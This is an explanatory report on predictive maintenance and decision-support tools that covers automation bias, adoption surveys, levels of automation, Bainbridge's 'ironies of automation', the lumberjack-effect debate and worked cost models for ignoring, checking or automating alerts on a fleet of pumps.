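# How much autonomy to give predictive maintenance and other decision-support tools

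## What predictive maintenance tools do and why their advice goes unused

Predictive maintenance means scheduling inspections and repairs based on a forecast of a machine's condition, rather than on a fixed calendar or after a breakdown. Factories, power stations, railways and water utilities use it for equipment whose failure is expensive or dangerous, such as pumps, turbines and gearboxes. Software makes the forecast from sensor data. In most plants this software is a decision-support tool, meaning it produces a prediction or recommendation and a person decides what to do. Even a good forecast helps prevent a failure only if someone acts on it, and people can err by ignoring a correct warning or by approving a mistaken one without checking.

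Maintenance crews can use several rules to decide when to work on a machine. Under calendar-based maintenance, a crew replaces a pump's bearing at fixed intervals, whatever its condition. Under condition-based maintenance, the crew acts when a measurement of the pump's current condition, such as its vibration, passes a limit. Under predictive maintenance, the crew acts when software estimates that the bearing will fail within a certain period. Under prescriptive maintenance, the software also recommends what to do and when, such as replacing the bearing this week.

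People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. The OECD chapter *AI in manufacturing* uses "condition-based" as another name for predictive maintenance and points out that industry practised it for decades before the current wave of AI. This loose usage matters when surveys count who uses predictive maintenance.

### One pump, from sensor reading to work order

Sensors on an imaginary cooling-water pump in a chemical plant record vibration, temperature and pressure. Software compares the readings with those of a healthy pump running at the same speed and load. In prognostics and health management (PHM), the engineering field that builds these tools, the usual method is to have a model estimate the value each signal should have, then subtract that estimate from the measured value (McDonnell, Balfe and colleagues, *Designing for Human-Centred Decision Support Systems in PHM*,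 2014). If the model estimates this pump's vibration at 2.8 millimetres per second and the sensor reads 4.1, the difference, or residual, is 1.3. The software turns the residual into an anomaly score, usually by combining it with the residuals of other signals.

When the score passes a set threshold, the software sends an alert. Whoever chooses the threshold faces a tradeoff, because a lower one catches more faults, and catches them earlier, but also produces more false alarms. A threshold alone also gives the crew no measure of how confident they should be in each alert.

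An anomaly score shows that something is unusual but not what it is. To identify the fault, the plant needs a diagnostic model, trained on past or simulated faults, that classifies the vibration pattern as imbalance, misalignment, failed lubrication or a bearing defect. The next step is to estimate the part's remaining useful life, the time or number of cycles it should keep working. If the estimate is 30 days, with a plausible range of 12 to 55, and the next planned shutdown is 20 days away, the 30-day figure suggests the part will last until then, but the range shows it could fail sooner. McDonnell and colleagues, drawing on earlier work in the field, argue that a remaining-life figure has little practical value without its uncertainty. The estimate also assumes a particular way of running the pump, so it changes if operators run it harder.

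Remaining life is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Reliable machines seldom break, so there are few failures to train a model on. The OECD adds that a model trained on one type of machine may perform poorly on another.

Once the tool has issued an alert and recommended replacing the bearing within seven days, people do the rest. Job titles vary between plants, but in a common arrangement the alert goes to a reliability engineer, who studies how equipment fails. The engineer looks at the trend and may send a technician to check the pump with a handheld vibration meter. If the engineer agrees with the recommendation, a planner turns it into a work order, which authorises the job and sets out the parts, crew and date. The planner checks that the storeroom has the bearing and looks for a time when production can spare the pump. A manager approves the downtime. The technician fits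 the new bearing and, ideally, writes down what the old one looked like.

That last note is easy to skip, but it is the main way to find out whether the alert was right. The person who needs it may not work at the plant. The OECD, citing 2024 data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reports that about 6% of EU manufacturers used off-the-shelf commercial AI and fewer than 2% developed their own, so the people able to retune a model often work for a supplier. Even a seller of maintenance software told the trade magazine Automation World that the biggest gaps include turning signals into maintenance actions and long-term ownership of the thresholds.

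### Good advice ignored, bad advice followed

Staff who receive the alert can ignore it, stop the pump, or investigate while it keeps running. Ignoring the alert is costly if the bearing is failing. Stopping a healthy pump wastes labour and production, and the crew may introduce a fault when they open it up. Investigating is safer, but a false alarm still takes up a few hours of staff time.

Complaints about unused tools are usually about good advice that was ignored, such as a correct estimate that nobody acted on before the pump seized. The opposite error, which gets less attention, occurs when a planner approves a bearing replacement because the software proposed it, although the technician's own reading was normal. Researchers call this automation bias, which means following a tool's output, or missing a problem it did not flag, despite available evidence to the contrary. The opposite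 tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting an algorithm's advice when one would have accepted it from a person, or when it outperforms one's own judgement.

Many rejections are rational and don't come from aversion to the tool. Sometimes staff have private information, meaning relevant facts that the tool lacks. The vibration may come from a valve that an operator half closed, or the whole pump may be due for replacement in ten days. McDonnell and colleagues list many such circumstances, including the cost of a shutdown at a given time, the availability of crews, changes in maintenance policy and the timing of regulators' audits. An override, in which a person replaces the tool's recommendation with another decision, can therefore lead to a better outcome.

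Failures are rare, so even a useful tool can produce mostly false alarms, and this explains much of the rest. Suppose a company monitors 1,000 pumps, 10 of which have a failing bearing this month. Its tool flags 9 of those 10, along with 5% of the 990 healthy pumps, or about 50. The crew receives about 59 alerts, of which 9 are true. A technician who checks six flagged pumps and finds five of them healthy is right to conclude that most alerts are false. An analyst can also be right to praise the model, because a flagged pump has about a 15% chance of a failing bearing, against 1% for a pump picked at random.

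Users have long complained about false alarms. McDonnell and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Ketteler, which drew on machine builders, users and suppliers in Japan, North America and Europe. It found that fewer than 38% of the users were satisfied with their monitoring systems. The main complaints were poor reliability, too many false alarms and complexity. The figure is far too old to describe current products, but the OECD still names false positives as a cause of lost trust.

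A manager who sees staff ignoring alerts may well set a target for usage, but that can lead to worse decisions. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are sound. At first the staff follow 70 of them, 68 sound and 2 unsound, so they handle 86 correctly (68 rightly followed and 18 rightly rejected). After a campaign to raise usage, they follow 95, 78 sound and 17 unsound, and handle only 81 correctly (78 rightly followed and 3 rightly rejected).

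The campaign could still have been worth it, but the usage rate alone can't show whether it was. Staff now ignore 10 fewer sound recommendations and follow 15 more unsound ones, so the company gains if ignoring a sound recommendation costs more than 1.5 times as much as a needless repair. That is probably true for a critical pump, but probably not for a cheap one with a spare.

It is, however, the figure a plant can easily collect. Nobody can directly observe whether a replaced bearing would have failed, although inspecting the old part gives a hint. When staff reject a recommendation and the pump keeps running for another month, the tool may have been wrong or merely early.

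### Trust, reliance and adoption

Discussions of these tools often run together several things that the pump pulls apart.

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a tool will serve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on the tool's output. An engineer may fully trust an alert but leave the pump running because the production manager refuses to stop the line. A technician who distrusts the software may still replace the bearing because a site rule demands a work order for every alert. Work orders are therefore better evidence of reliance than a questionnaire about trust. According to earlier research summarised by McDonnell and colleagues, trust and use tend to go together, but the tool's usefulness and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect use.

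People can rely on a tool in two ways. Compliance means acting when the tool raises an alert. Reliance on silence means leaving equipment alone because the tool has not raised one. (Many human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this second form simply "reliance".) One crew may act on every alert and still check the pumps each month with a vibration meter, because they doubt that no alert means the pumps are healthy. Another may dismiss half the alerts and yet have cancelled its monthly checks. The second crew is in the worse position, but its records will hardly show this, because the log includes dismissed alerts but not the inspections the crew no longer makes.

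Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The scores of 86 and 81 in the example of 100 recommendations measure this. Staff can only achieve it if they can tell the cases apart, such as through a second measurement, a stated uncertainty, or knowledge of the conditions under which the model does badly. However, "right" refers to the outcome, which the crew cannot know in advance. If 15% of alerts are true, a crew that ignores them all will be right 85% of the time, but that may still be a terrible policy.

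An organisation has adopted a tool when it has acquired it and put it into use. A plant can have adopted a tool, with a paid licence and sensors streaming data, while nobody on the night shift opens the dashboard. Many firms do not get even that far. *Predictive Maintenance*, a University of Gothenburg thesis based on nine respondents in industrial roles, found that firms that saw value in the technology often got no further than evaluating it.

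### How many firms use these tools

Official statistics for 2025 and 2026 give no good figure for predictive maintenance alone. They cover AI in general or broad groups of AI tasks, and the groups differ between surveys.

The most useful European number comes from Eurostat's 2024 survey of enterprises with at least ten employees, as reported by the OECD. About 10.6% of EU manufacturers used at least one AI technology, and 26% of those, or 2.8% of all manufacturers, used it for production processes. This category includes quality control and autonomous robots as well as predictive maintenance. The share was highest in petroleum refining, at 10.7%, and was 7.6% in pharmaceuticals. Ireland's Central Statistics Office reports that 3.3% of enterprises used AI for production processes in 2025, but it doesn't list maintenance separately either.

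American figures look much higher, largely because the question is broader. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants and finds that 22.8% used any AI as of 2021. The response rate was 68%. According to the longer working paper, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the questionnaire defined AI as a machine-based system that learns about its environment and makes "relevant predictions, recommendations or decisions" for an objective that people set. It covered six business functions, including equipment maintenance, and had separate questions about particular technologies such as machine vision. A plant that used AI only to forecast sales therefore counts towards the 22.8%. The average intensity of use was far lower, at around 8%.

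More recent American data cover the whole economy. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, according to a Federal Reserve (2026) note. This makes it risky to compare the figures with earlier years, and they are now an even less useful measure of AI use in maintaining equipment such as pumps.

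The closest official survey question, from 2021, was about connected sensors and did not mention forecasts. Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things in enterprises* reports that, among energy and water suppliers that used connected devices, 41% used them for condition-based maintenance.

Vendors do publish figures for predictive maintenance itself. *UK manufacturers boost predictive maintenance to 22%* (Tarre, 2026) reports a survey for Fluke, a maker of test and monitoring instruments, in which use among British manufacturers rose from 9% to 22%. Fluke has an interest in the result, so the figure is no basis for an estimate of adoption.

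The true share could be lower than 2.8%, because some of the manufacturers counted use AI only for quality control. It could also be higher, because a plant that forecasts bearing wear with a simple statistical trend line practises predictive maintenance but may truthfully report using no AI. None of these surveys measures how much plants rely on the tools, so a plant that ignores every alert still counts as a user.

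### What kinds of evidence exist

Evidence on how people treat a tool's advice comes from laboratory experiments, work records, field trials, interviews, accident reports and audits. Few controlled studies have been done in maintenance, although much has been published about it. The review *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) gathered 63 journal articles on tools that explain their output to a person who takes part in the decision. Controlled trials are difficult because failures are rare, so a trial needs many machines or many years. Plants will not let pumps fail at random to test which warnings were true, and once a machine is repaired, no one can observe what would have happened without the repair. Much of the controlled evidence therefore comes from retail, medicine and aviation, where researchers can check the outcomes of more decisions.

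## Levels of automation and the point where advice becomes delegated control

A vibration chart and a program that shuts down a pump can both count as predictive maintenance, but a plant that installs the program hands over much more of the decision. Human-factors researchers compare such tools by how much of a task the computer does. They have two main scales, one for the choice of an action and one for the whole path from measurement to action.

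### Ten levels and four stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank wrote the older scale in 1978, in an MIT report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Most people now know it in the shorter wording of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In outline, the ten levels are:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
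2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether it informs the person.
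10. The computer selects and carries out every action and ignores the person.

The scale covers only how an action is chosen and carried out, not how the computer gathers and interprets evidence. An engineer given only a vibration chart and an engineer given a full diagnosis are both at level 1 if each has to work out alone what to do about the pump.

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by dividing a task into four stages. In the pump example, acquiring information means sampling the vibration. Analysing it means turning the readings into an anomaly score, a diagnosis and an estimate of remaining life. Selecting a decision means choosing a response, such as replacing the bearing within seven days. Carrying it out means issuing the work order, buying the part or stopping the motor. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Software might diagnose the fault alone while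 an engineer chooses the remedy, or a technician might diagnose it by ear and enter a code that makes the software schedule the job.

The table places five versions of one tool on both scales.

| Version of the tool | Stages the software performs | Level | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of the pump's vibration | Acquisition | 1 | Nothing happens |
| Alert with the likely fault and remaining life | Acquisition, analysis | 1 | Nothing happens |
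| Recommended repair, with a ready-made work order to approve | Acquisition, analysis, selection, and execution once approved | 5 | The order waits |
| Work order that goes out after 24 hours unless the planner cancels it | All four | 6 | The crew gets the job |
| Tool that orders the parts, stops the pump and then notifies the planner | All four | 7 | The pump has already stopped |

Some of these placements are debatable. An alert that ends with "inspect this pump" arguably suggests an action, which would put it at level 4. A recommended repair without a ready-made order would also be at level 4. Adding a ready-made order with one-click approval removes an accidental check, because a planner who has to write the order must look up the part, the crew and the date, and may notice that the whole pump is due for replacement next week.

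Levels of automation also apply to individual actions rather than whole tools. The same software might order a bearing without approval but need approval to stop the pump. A supplier's description of a product as "level 6" is of little use until the plant knows which actions it covers.

### Where control formally changes hands

Control is delegated when a tool's output takes effect unless a person steps in. On the ten-level scale, the formal boundary therefore falls between level 5, where the computer acts only if a person approves, and level 6, where it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time.

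The choice between the approval rule and the veto rule determines which mistake the plant risks when the planner is absent or too busy to look. If the planner is off sick, the work order sits in the queue under the approval rule and the bearing may fail, whereas under the veto rule the order goes out and the crew may open a healthy pump.

A veto is of little use if nobody can exercise it in time. If a 24-hour veto window opens at six on Friday evening and the planner returns on Monday morning, the window has closed before the planner can object. When the tool acts first and sends a notice afterwards, the planner can at best undo the action. That may be enough for a parts order, which the planner can cancel by phone, but restarting a chemical process that the tool has shut down could lose a day's production.

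Automatic action is sometimes the right choice. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) suggested automatic shutdown wherever stopping the process is simple and cheap. She also thought it necessary for failures that develop within seconds, since no operator could work out what was happening in time. People have much more time to think when a bearing wears out over several weeks.

The ten levels don't account for control that people delegate by relying on the absence of alerts. Once a crew has cancelled its monthly checks, equipment goes uninspected unless the tool sends an alert or someone steps in. This arrangement fits the definition of delegated control, even though a tool that only sends alerts is at level 1 and has no power to act on them.

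### Signing without checking

Control can also pass to a tool when a person still has to approve its advice. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI aids meant to support a person's decision process often end up automating it. The person then risks becoming a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. Their argument is about design and doesn't measure how often this happens, but a plant can look for signs of it in its own records.

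Suppose a planner approves 200 work orders in an hour. That leaves 18 seconds for each, enough to read the name of the pump and the proposed repair, and perhaps glance at a graph. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking all 200 would take ten hours.

The average can also hide large differences in the time spent on each order. The planner may have spent three minutes on each of 15 critical pumps, leaving about five seconds of the hour for each of the other 185 orders. That could be sensible if those were routine lubrication jobs, but it would be worrying if they included 40 shutdowns.

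When nobody checks anything, the approval step has no function. Bainbridge similarly argued that if operators only pass a computer's instructions on to the plant, the computer could just as well trigger a more reliable device. The signature may even do harm if a manager takes it as proof that an engineer has examined the case.

A planner's approval is a real check only if the planner has the time and evidence to review the case, the competence to interpret that evidence and the power to refuse. If all of these are in place and the tool is sometimes wrong, the planner should refuse some of its recommendations. A plant can look for signs of each condition, but all of these signs can mislead.

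The log records how long each order stayed open before approval. A very short interval is good evidence that nobody checked the order, unless the check took place elsewhere, such as at a morning meeting. A long interval is much weaker evidence that someone did check it, because the planner may have left the order open while doing something else.

To judge what information the planner had, an auditor can check whether the planner opened the vibration trend or a technician took a separate reading. But the planner may have opened the graph without understanding it. The graph may also rely on the same loose sensor as the recommendation, in which case it will seem to confirm the tool's mistake.

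A plant can test a planner's competence by presenting old cases with known outcomes and hiding the tool's answer. But most of these cases involve pumps that somebody opened or that broke down, so the test leaves out healthy-looking pumps that nobody examined. A planner who does well without time pressure may also do worse with 200 orders waiting.

A planner's power to refuse a tool's recommendation depends on effort as well as on written rules. If approval takes one click but refusal takes a ten-minute form and a call to the production manager, planners will refuse less often than the rules allow. An auditor can measure this effort. Planners may also be influenced by what happened to the last planner who refused a repair shortly before a breakdown, which is harder for an auditor to find out.

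The actual refusal rate means little without the tool's error rate, even though it seems the most direct test. Suppose the planner refuses 2 of the 200 orders. If 80% of recommendations are sound, as in the earlier example, 40 of the 200 are unsound and at least 38 of those went through. If 99% are sound, only 2 are unsound, and the planner may have caught both. But the refusal rate would be the same if the planner had refused 2 sound recommendations and approved both unsound ones.

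A second engineer can help separate these cases by reviewing a random sample of approved orders without seeing the tool's reasoning. If 38 of the 198 approved orders are unsound, a sample of 20 should contain about four of them and has only about a 1% chance of containing none. If at most two are unsound, the sample will probably contain none. This assumes the second engineer can recognise an unsound order, which is not guaranteed. The review also takes time that the plant could spend on repairs.

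Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Occasionally planting a false recommendation to see whether anyone objects is milder, but staff who discover the test may also stop trusting the tool.

### Why supervising a tool is hard: Bainbridge's argument

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, explained why people whose main job is to supervise automation struggle to do it well. She wrote mainly about industrial processes such as chemical production, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect.

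Her argument begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and so automates as much as possible, leaving them the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them. They generally have to watch the system and take over or call someone when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and people lose skills they do not use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may now perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also recall how the plant behaves more easily if they use that knowledge often, and they learn it properly only by acting on the plant and seeing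 the result. Bainbridge adds that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant is doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond immediately to a failure doesn't have that time, and must act on very little information when conditions are abnormal and the task is harder than usual.

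Bainbridge's next premise comes from vigilance experiments, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking in what they are.

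A company installs a computer to make decisions because it can decide faster than a person and take more factors into account. For the same reasons, the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether it seems acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to assess it. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

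She concluded from these premises that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practice on a simulator. Where people must check the computer's decisions in detail, she wanted it to use methods and a pace they could follow, even if that was technically less efficient.

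The argument applies only partly to predictive maintenance. The half-hour limit applies to people who watch a display continuously, whereas a reliability engineer looks after receiving an alert. A worn bearing usually leaves hours or days to investigate the pump's condition. The tool is also easier to check than a fast process controller, because a technician can walk to the pump with a handheld meter and take their own measurements.

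The premise about lost skill carries over more directly. A technician who has stopped interpreting vibration patterns will be less able to tell when the software has mistaken misalignment for a bearing defect. The problem of who notices a failed alarm also carries over, since nobody can check all 1,000 pumps with a handheld meter every day to confirm that those without alerts are healthy.

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and did not test it as a whole. Some of her evidence also suggests that operators do not always accept automation passively. In one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. In a study by Ephrath that she describes, performance was worse with computer support because operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer only added to their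 work.

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) describe an irony as a solution that increases the problem it was supposed to reduce, and apply the term to the human factors field's own reliance on training, procedures, design and automation. A compulsory approval step could become an irony in this sense if it leads the people who build the model and those who carry out the repair to assume that someone else has done the checking.

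### What experiments found when automation failed

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published a meta-analysis that tested part of this reasoning. They statistically combined the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A tool had a higher degree of automation if it covered later stages of the task or did more within a stage. The experiments came from fields such as aviation and process control, and none tested a maintenance tool.

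The authors used six measures. Four were of performance, on the main task and on any side task, both while the automation worked and after it failed and participants had to continue by hand. The fifth was participants' ratings of their own workload, and the sixth was situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what the system was doing. Because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, the authors ranked the conditions within each experiment by how automated they were and by each measure. They then calculated how closely the rankings matched using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (perfectly matched).

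More automation was associated with better routine performance on the main task (an average coefficient of +0.51 over 16 experiments) but worse performance after a breakdown (−0.34 over nine). Wickens and his co-authors call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. More automation was also associated with lower awareness, with an average coefficient of −0.29 over 11 experiments, though only five of them found a loss, while four found no effect and two found a gain. Workload tended to fall with more automation, but the relation was weak.

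Their most important claim for decision support concerns the boundary between analysing information and selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared tools on either side of this boundary, the benefit in routine work was larger, at +0.68, and the relation with performance after a breakdown was far more negative, at −0.90. The authors suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation and therefore cope better when they lose the tool. They recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern.

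In the pump example, this is the step from an alert with a diagnosis to a recommended repair. It comes before the formal boundary between approval and veto, so staff could lose some of their ability to cope while they still officially have full authority.

The figure of −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks. According to the study's table of results, only two of those six experiments measured performance on the main task after a breakdown. The coefficients also come from rankings based on statistical significance, so they measure how consistently conditions differed but not by how much, and a value near −1 does not mean that performance collapsed.

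A "breakdown" in this analysis meant that the automation stopped completely and participants took over. Maintenance staff are more likely to face a tool that is still running but gives a wrong recommendation. The meta-analysis counted following such advice as a sign of lost awareness, so its weaker and more mixed results on awareness may be more relevant to a planner.

### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

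Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in realistic simulators, doubt that these findings apply to complex workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Two of the four used military personnel, one air traffic controllers and one airline pilots. Three of the four measured awareness, and none found that it fell as automation increased. However, only the study of air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown. It found no effect, but one study is weak evidence that professionals are unaffected.

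The two researchers then analysed their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant ran realistic test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, both by hand and with a computer system at three increasing degrees of automation. They also had to deal with a valve that failed to close. On the lumberjack account, more automation should have reduced the crews' workload and awareness and made them worse at handling the failure. Instead, their awareness increased, and the researchers did not find the predicted effects on workload or failure handling.

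Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), rejected this as a test of their theory. Their main objection was that the failure was in the valve, which was part of the plant, rather than in the computer system that guided the crews. One would expect a working support system to help people handle a faulty valve, or at least not to make them worse at it.

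They also objected that the study measured awareness by asking operators how important various readings were in a given state of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance under failure, and with eight crews in each condition it may have been too small to detect a difference. Finally, the crews' ratings of their own experience of being "out of the loop" did follow the pattern that the theory predicts, and Wickens and colleagues thought the original analysis had given these ratings too little weight.

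The objection about the valve is the strongest of these. In maintenance terms, the experiment resembles a test of how well a crew handles a failing pump while the prediction tool is working, so it shows little about what happens when the tool is wrong about the pump. It is some evidence that automation of this kind need not leave professionals less informed, although the disagreement over how to measure awareness weakens that evidence.

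In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis had too few studies of real operators in complex settings, and consider it an open question whether the effect extends to such settings.

The argument has since moved to what should count as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined the term either too narrowly, as only a sudden loss of function, or too broadly, as any case in which the automation behaves in a way its user does not expect. The paper reviews three aviation safety events that do not fit the narrow definition.

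Maintenance tools can go wrong in ways that a narrow definition of failure leaves out. A technician may fit a sensor in the wrong place, or a plant may apply a model to a type of pump that was not in its training data. In both cases the software runs normally and sends plausible recommendations. Laboratory studies also tend to make automation fail at random and at a fixed rate, so participants can learn how often it fails but not under what conditions. Experienced plant staff, however, may know that a tool is unreliable during start-up and check it more closely then.

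The experiments give maintenance managers reason to be cautious about letting software choose repairs if staff would have to choose them alone after a breakdown. The experiments cannot show how much worse those staff would do, and none in the dispute followed people for the years over which Bainbridge expected skills to fade.

### Why the levels do not tell a designer what to choose

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens offered their model in 2000 as "an objective basis" for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. Sheridan remarked in the same year that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The main objection to the levels is that a designer can classify a tool correctly and still not know whether to build it.

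Jamieson and Skraaning give two examples of practitioners who gave up on levels of automation. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked cockpit automation in a simple order of levels. The airlines found that pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fit a single order, so they revised the policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker said his technical group had spent five or six meetings on the levels, then asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody did.

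The same researchers, when working on highly automated nuclear plants, faced questions they could not answer from the literature on levels of automation. For example, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated systems or with one system that coordinates the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it. A plant that introduces a maintenance tool must make similar decisions, such as whether alerts go to one engineer or to the whole shift.

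Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach and argues that researchers can address some of the concerns about its use in design by both simplifying and elaborating the model. The four stages help a plant describe exactly what it is handing over. The boundary between analysis and selection also gives designers something specific to test, whether or not the lumberjack effect holds up.

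But even if the effect is real, it does not establish which level is best. The 2014 meta-analysis found no threshold below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks. To weigh better routine performance against worse performance after a failure, designers need to know how often the tool fails and how much each outcome costs. A tool that automatically orders a cheap filter and one that automatically stops a turbine are both at level 7 if they notify the planner afterwards. Yet a plant could reasonably accept the first and refuse the second, because it can return an unwanted filter but cannot recover a day's lost electricity.

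## When following, checking or automating a recommendation pays

A plant that knows how often its tool is wrong, and what each mistake costs, can work out whether to ignore the tool's alerts, check them or act on them automatically. For each policy, it multiplies the cost of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the policy with the lowest total. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a calculation of this kind for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It requires the rates at which each of them misses failures and raises false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and how often failures occur.

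### A cost model for 1,000 pumps

This example adds costs to the earlier one. All figures are invented. Of 1,000 pumps, 1% will fail this month, and the tool flags 90% of the pumps that will fail and 5% of the rest. On average it raises 58.5 alerts, of which 9 (15%) are true. A repair costs 2,000 euros and always prevents the failure. A failure costs 30,000 euros, including lost production.

If the crew ignores every alert, 10 pumps fail and the company loses 300,000 euros. If the crew repairs every flagged pump, the company loses 147,000 euros: 58.5 × 2,000 = 117,000 for the repairs and 30,000 for the one failure the tool missed. Following the tool is cheaper even though about five in six alerts are false, because one failure costs as much as 15 repairs.

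Suppose a technician can inspect a pump for 300 euros and always tell whether it is faulty. Inspecting the flagged pumps costs 58.5 × 300 = 17,550 euros. Repairing the 9 faulty ones costs 18,000, and the missed failure again costs 30,000. The total falls to 65,550 euros.

| What the crew does | Inspections | Repairs | Failures | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every alert | 0 | 0 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
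| Repairs every flagged pump | 0 | 117,000 | 30,000 | 147,000 |
| Inspects every flagged pump and repairs the faulty ones | 17,550 | 18,000 | 30,000 | 65,550 |
| Inspects all 1,000 pumps without using the tool | 300,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 320,000 |

The last row shows that inspecting every pump costs slightly more than letting them fail. Inspections therefore save money only if the crew knows which pumps to check, and the tool's value comes from identifying them.

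Real inspectors make mistakes. Maintenance staff use the term "no fault found" when equipment reported as faulty passes its tests. Some of this equipment is healthy, but some has a fault that the test missed. In *A research study of no fault found (NFF)*, Hockley and Lacey (2016) describe such cases as a continuing drain on the Royal Air Force's money and aircraft availability.

Suppose inspectors wrongly dismiss a share *m* of the true alerts. Each wrong dismissal costs an extra 28,000 euros, because it leads to a 30,000-euro failure instead of a 2,000-euro repair. With 9 true alerts, the total becomes 65,550 + 252,000*m*. At *m* = 10% it is 90,750, still much cheaper than automatic repair. Checking costs less than automatic repair only while 252,000*m* is below 81,450, which means *m* must be below about 32%. A planner who spends a few seconds on each order could easily do worse than that,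 and the company would then save money by removing the check.

The share of pumps that a tool classifies correctly doesn't show whether following, checking or automating its recommendations pays. A tool that never raised an alert would miss every failure but still classify 99% of the pumps correctly, while the tool in the example classifies only 95% correctly. *Cost-Sensitive Learning for Predictive Maintenance* (2018) makes the same criticism of the F1-score, a common measure that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alerts that are true. The score favours models that forecast many failures correctly but usually leaves out what each kind of error costs.

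### Three bands for a single pump

The crew can make the same comparison for one pump, if the tool gives a probability *p* that it will fail this month. With a perfect inspection, the expected costs in euros are:

- Leave the pump alone: 30,000*p*
- Inspect it, and repair it if faulty: 300 + 2,000*p*
- Repair it without inspection: 2,000

Leaving the pump alone costs as much as inspecting it when 30,000*p* = 300 + 2,000*p*, or *p* = 300/28,000, about 1.1%. Inspecting it costs as much as repairing it when 300 + 2,000*p* = 2,000, or *p* = 85%. The crew should leave the pump alone below 1.1%, inspect it between 1.1% and 85%, and repair it without inspection above 85%.

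If inspectors wrongly dismiss 10% of faulty pumps, a faulty pump costs 2,000 euros nine times out of ten and 30,000 the tenth time, an average of 4,800. Inspection now costs 300 + 4,800*p*. The lower limit barely moves, to 1.2%, but the upper limit falls to 1,700/4,800, or about 35%, which greatly widens the range in which automatic repair is cheaper.

These bands explain the totals for the 1,000 pumps. Before the tool runs, every pump has a 1% chance of failing, just too low to justify an inspection. An alert raises the chance to 15%, well inside the inspection band. Without an alert it falls to about 0.1%, since only one of the 941.5 unflagged pumps is failing.

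The idea comes from medicine. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for a physician who is unsure whether a patient has a disease. The physician should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, treat without further tests if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test and follow the result if it is between them.

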